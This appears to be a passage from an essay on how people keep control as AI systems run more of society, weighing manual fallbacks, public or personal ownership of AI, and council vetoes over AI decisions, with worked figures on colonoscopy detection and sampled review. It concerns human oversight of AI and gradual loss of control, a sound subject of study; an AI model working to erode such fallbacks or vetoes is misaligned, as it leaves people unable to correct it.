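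A working fallback lets people manage when the AI fails or its owner cuts them off. After the Polish study, experts called for doctors to practise regularly without AI, The Decoder reported. If AI raises detection by 5 percentage points, doing one colonoscopy in ten without it means finding adenomas in five fewer patients per thousand. A hospital that skipped this practice would have better figures until it had to work without AI. Fallbacks also fail when the system becomes too large for them. Doctors can go back to searching by eye, but no number of clerks could take over an economy thousands of times as large as today's. Its fallback would have to be simpler machines that people still understood.

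Owning the AI gives people an income and some control without requiring them to work. A public fund like Norway's could spread the income widely, but it would fail if a government seized the fund, if managers diluted its share, or if owners approved deals they didn't understand. People could also own a personal AI. Someone who keeps a copy on their own computer doesn't have to accept a company's updates or worry that the company will switch it off. But the copy falls behind newer models, and its owner may have to choose between an adviser they control and a newer one capable enough to win a dispute with their bank.

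A veto keeps people in the decision itself, but it can fail when there are too many decisions to review. If a council receives 10,000 AI decisions a year, 1% of them bad, and has time to study 500 at random, it will see about five of the 100 bad ones. It would do better to set budgets and rules, and to study the decisions that would be hardest to reverse. Competition is a harder problem, because a country that often vetoes AI decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. Douglas thinks that red tape of this kind is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

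A veto also depends on the other safeguards. If rejecting the AI's budget would close the hospital, the council will approve it, even if it thinks the budget is bad. The council can reject the budget and keep the hospital open if the doctors can still work without the AI, or if the town owns another system that could run the hospital.
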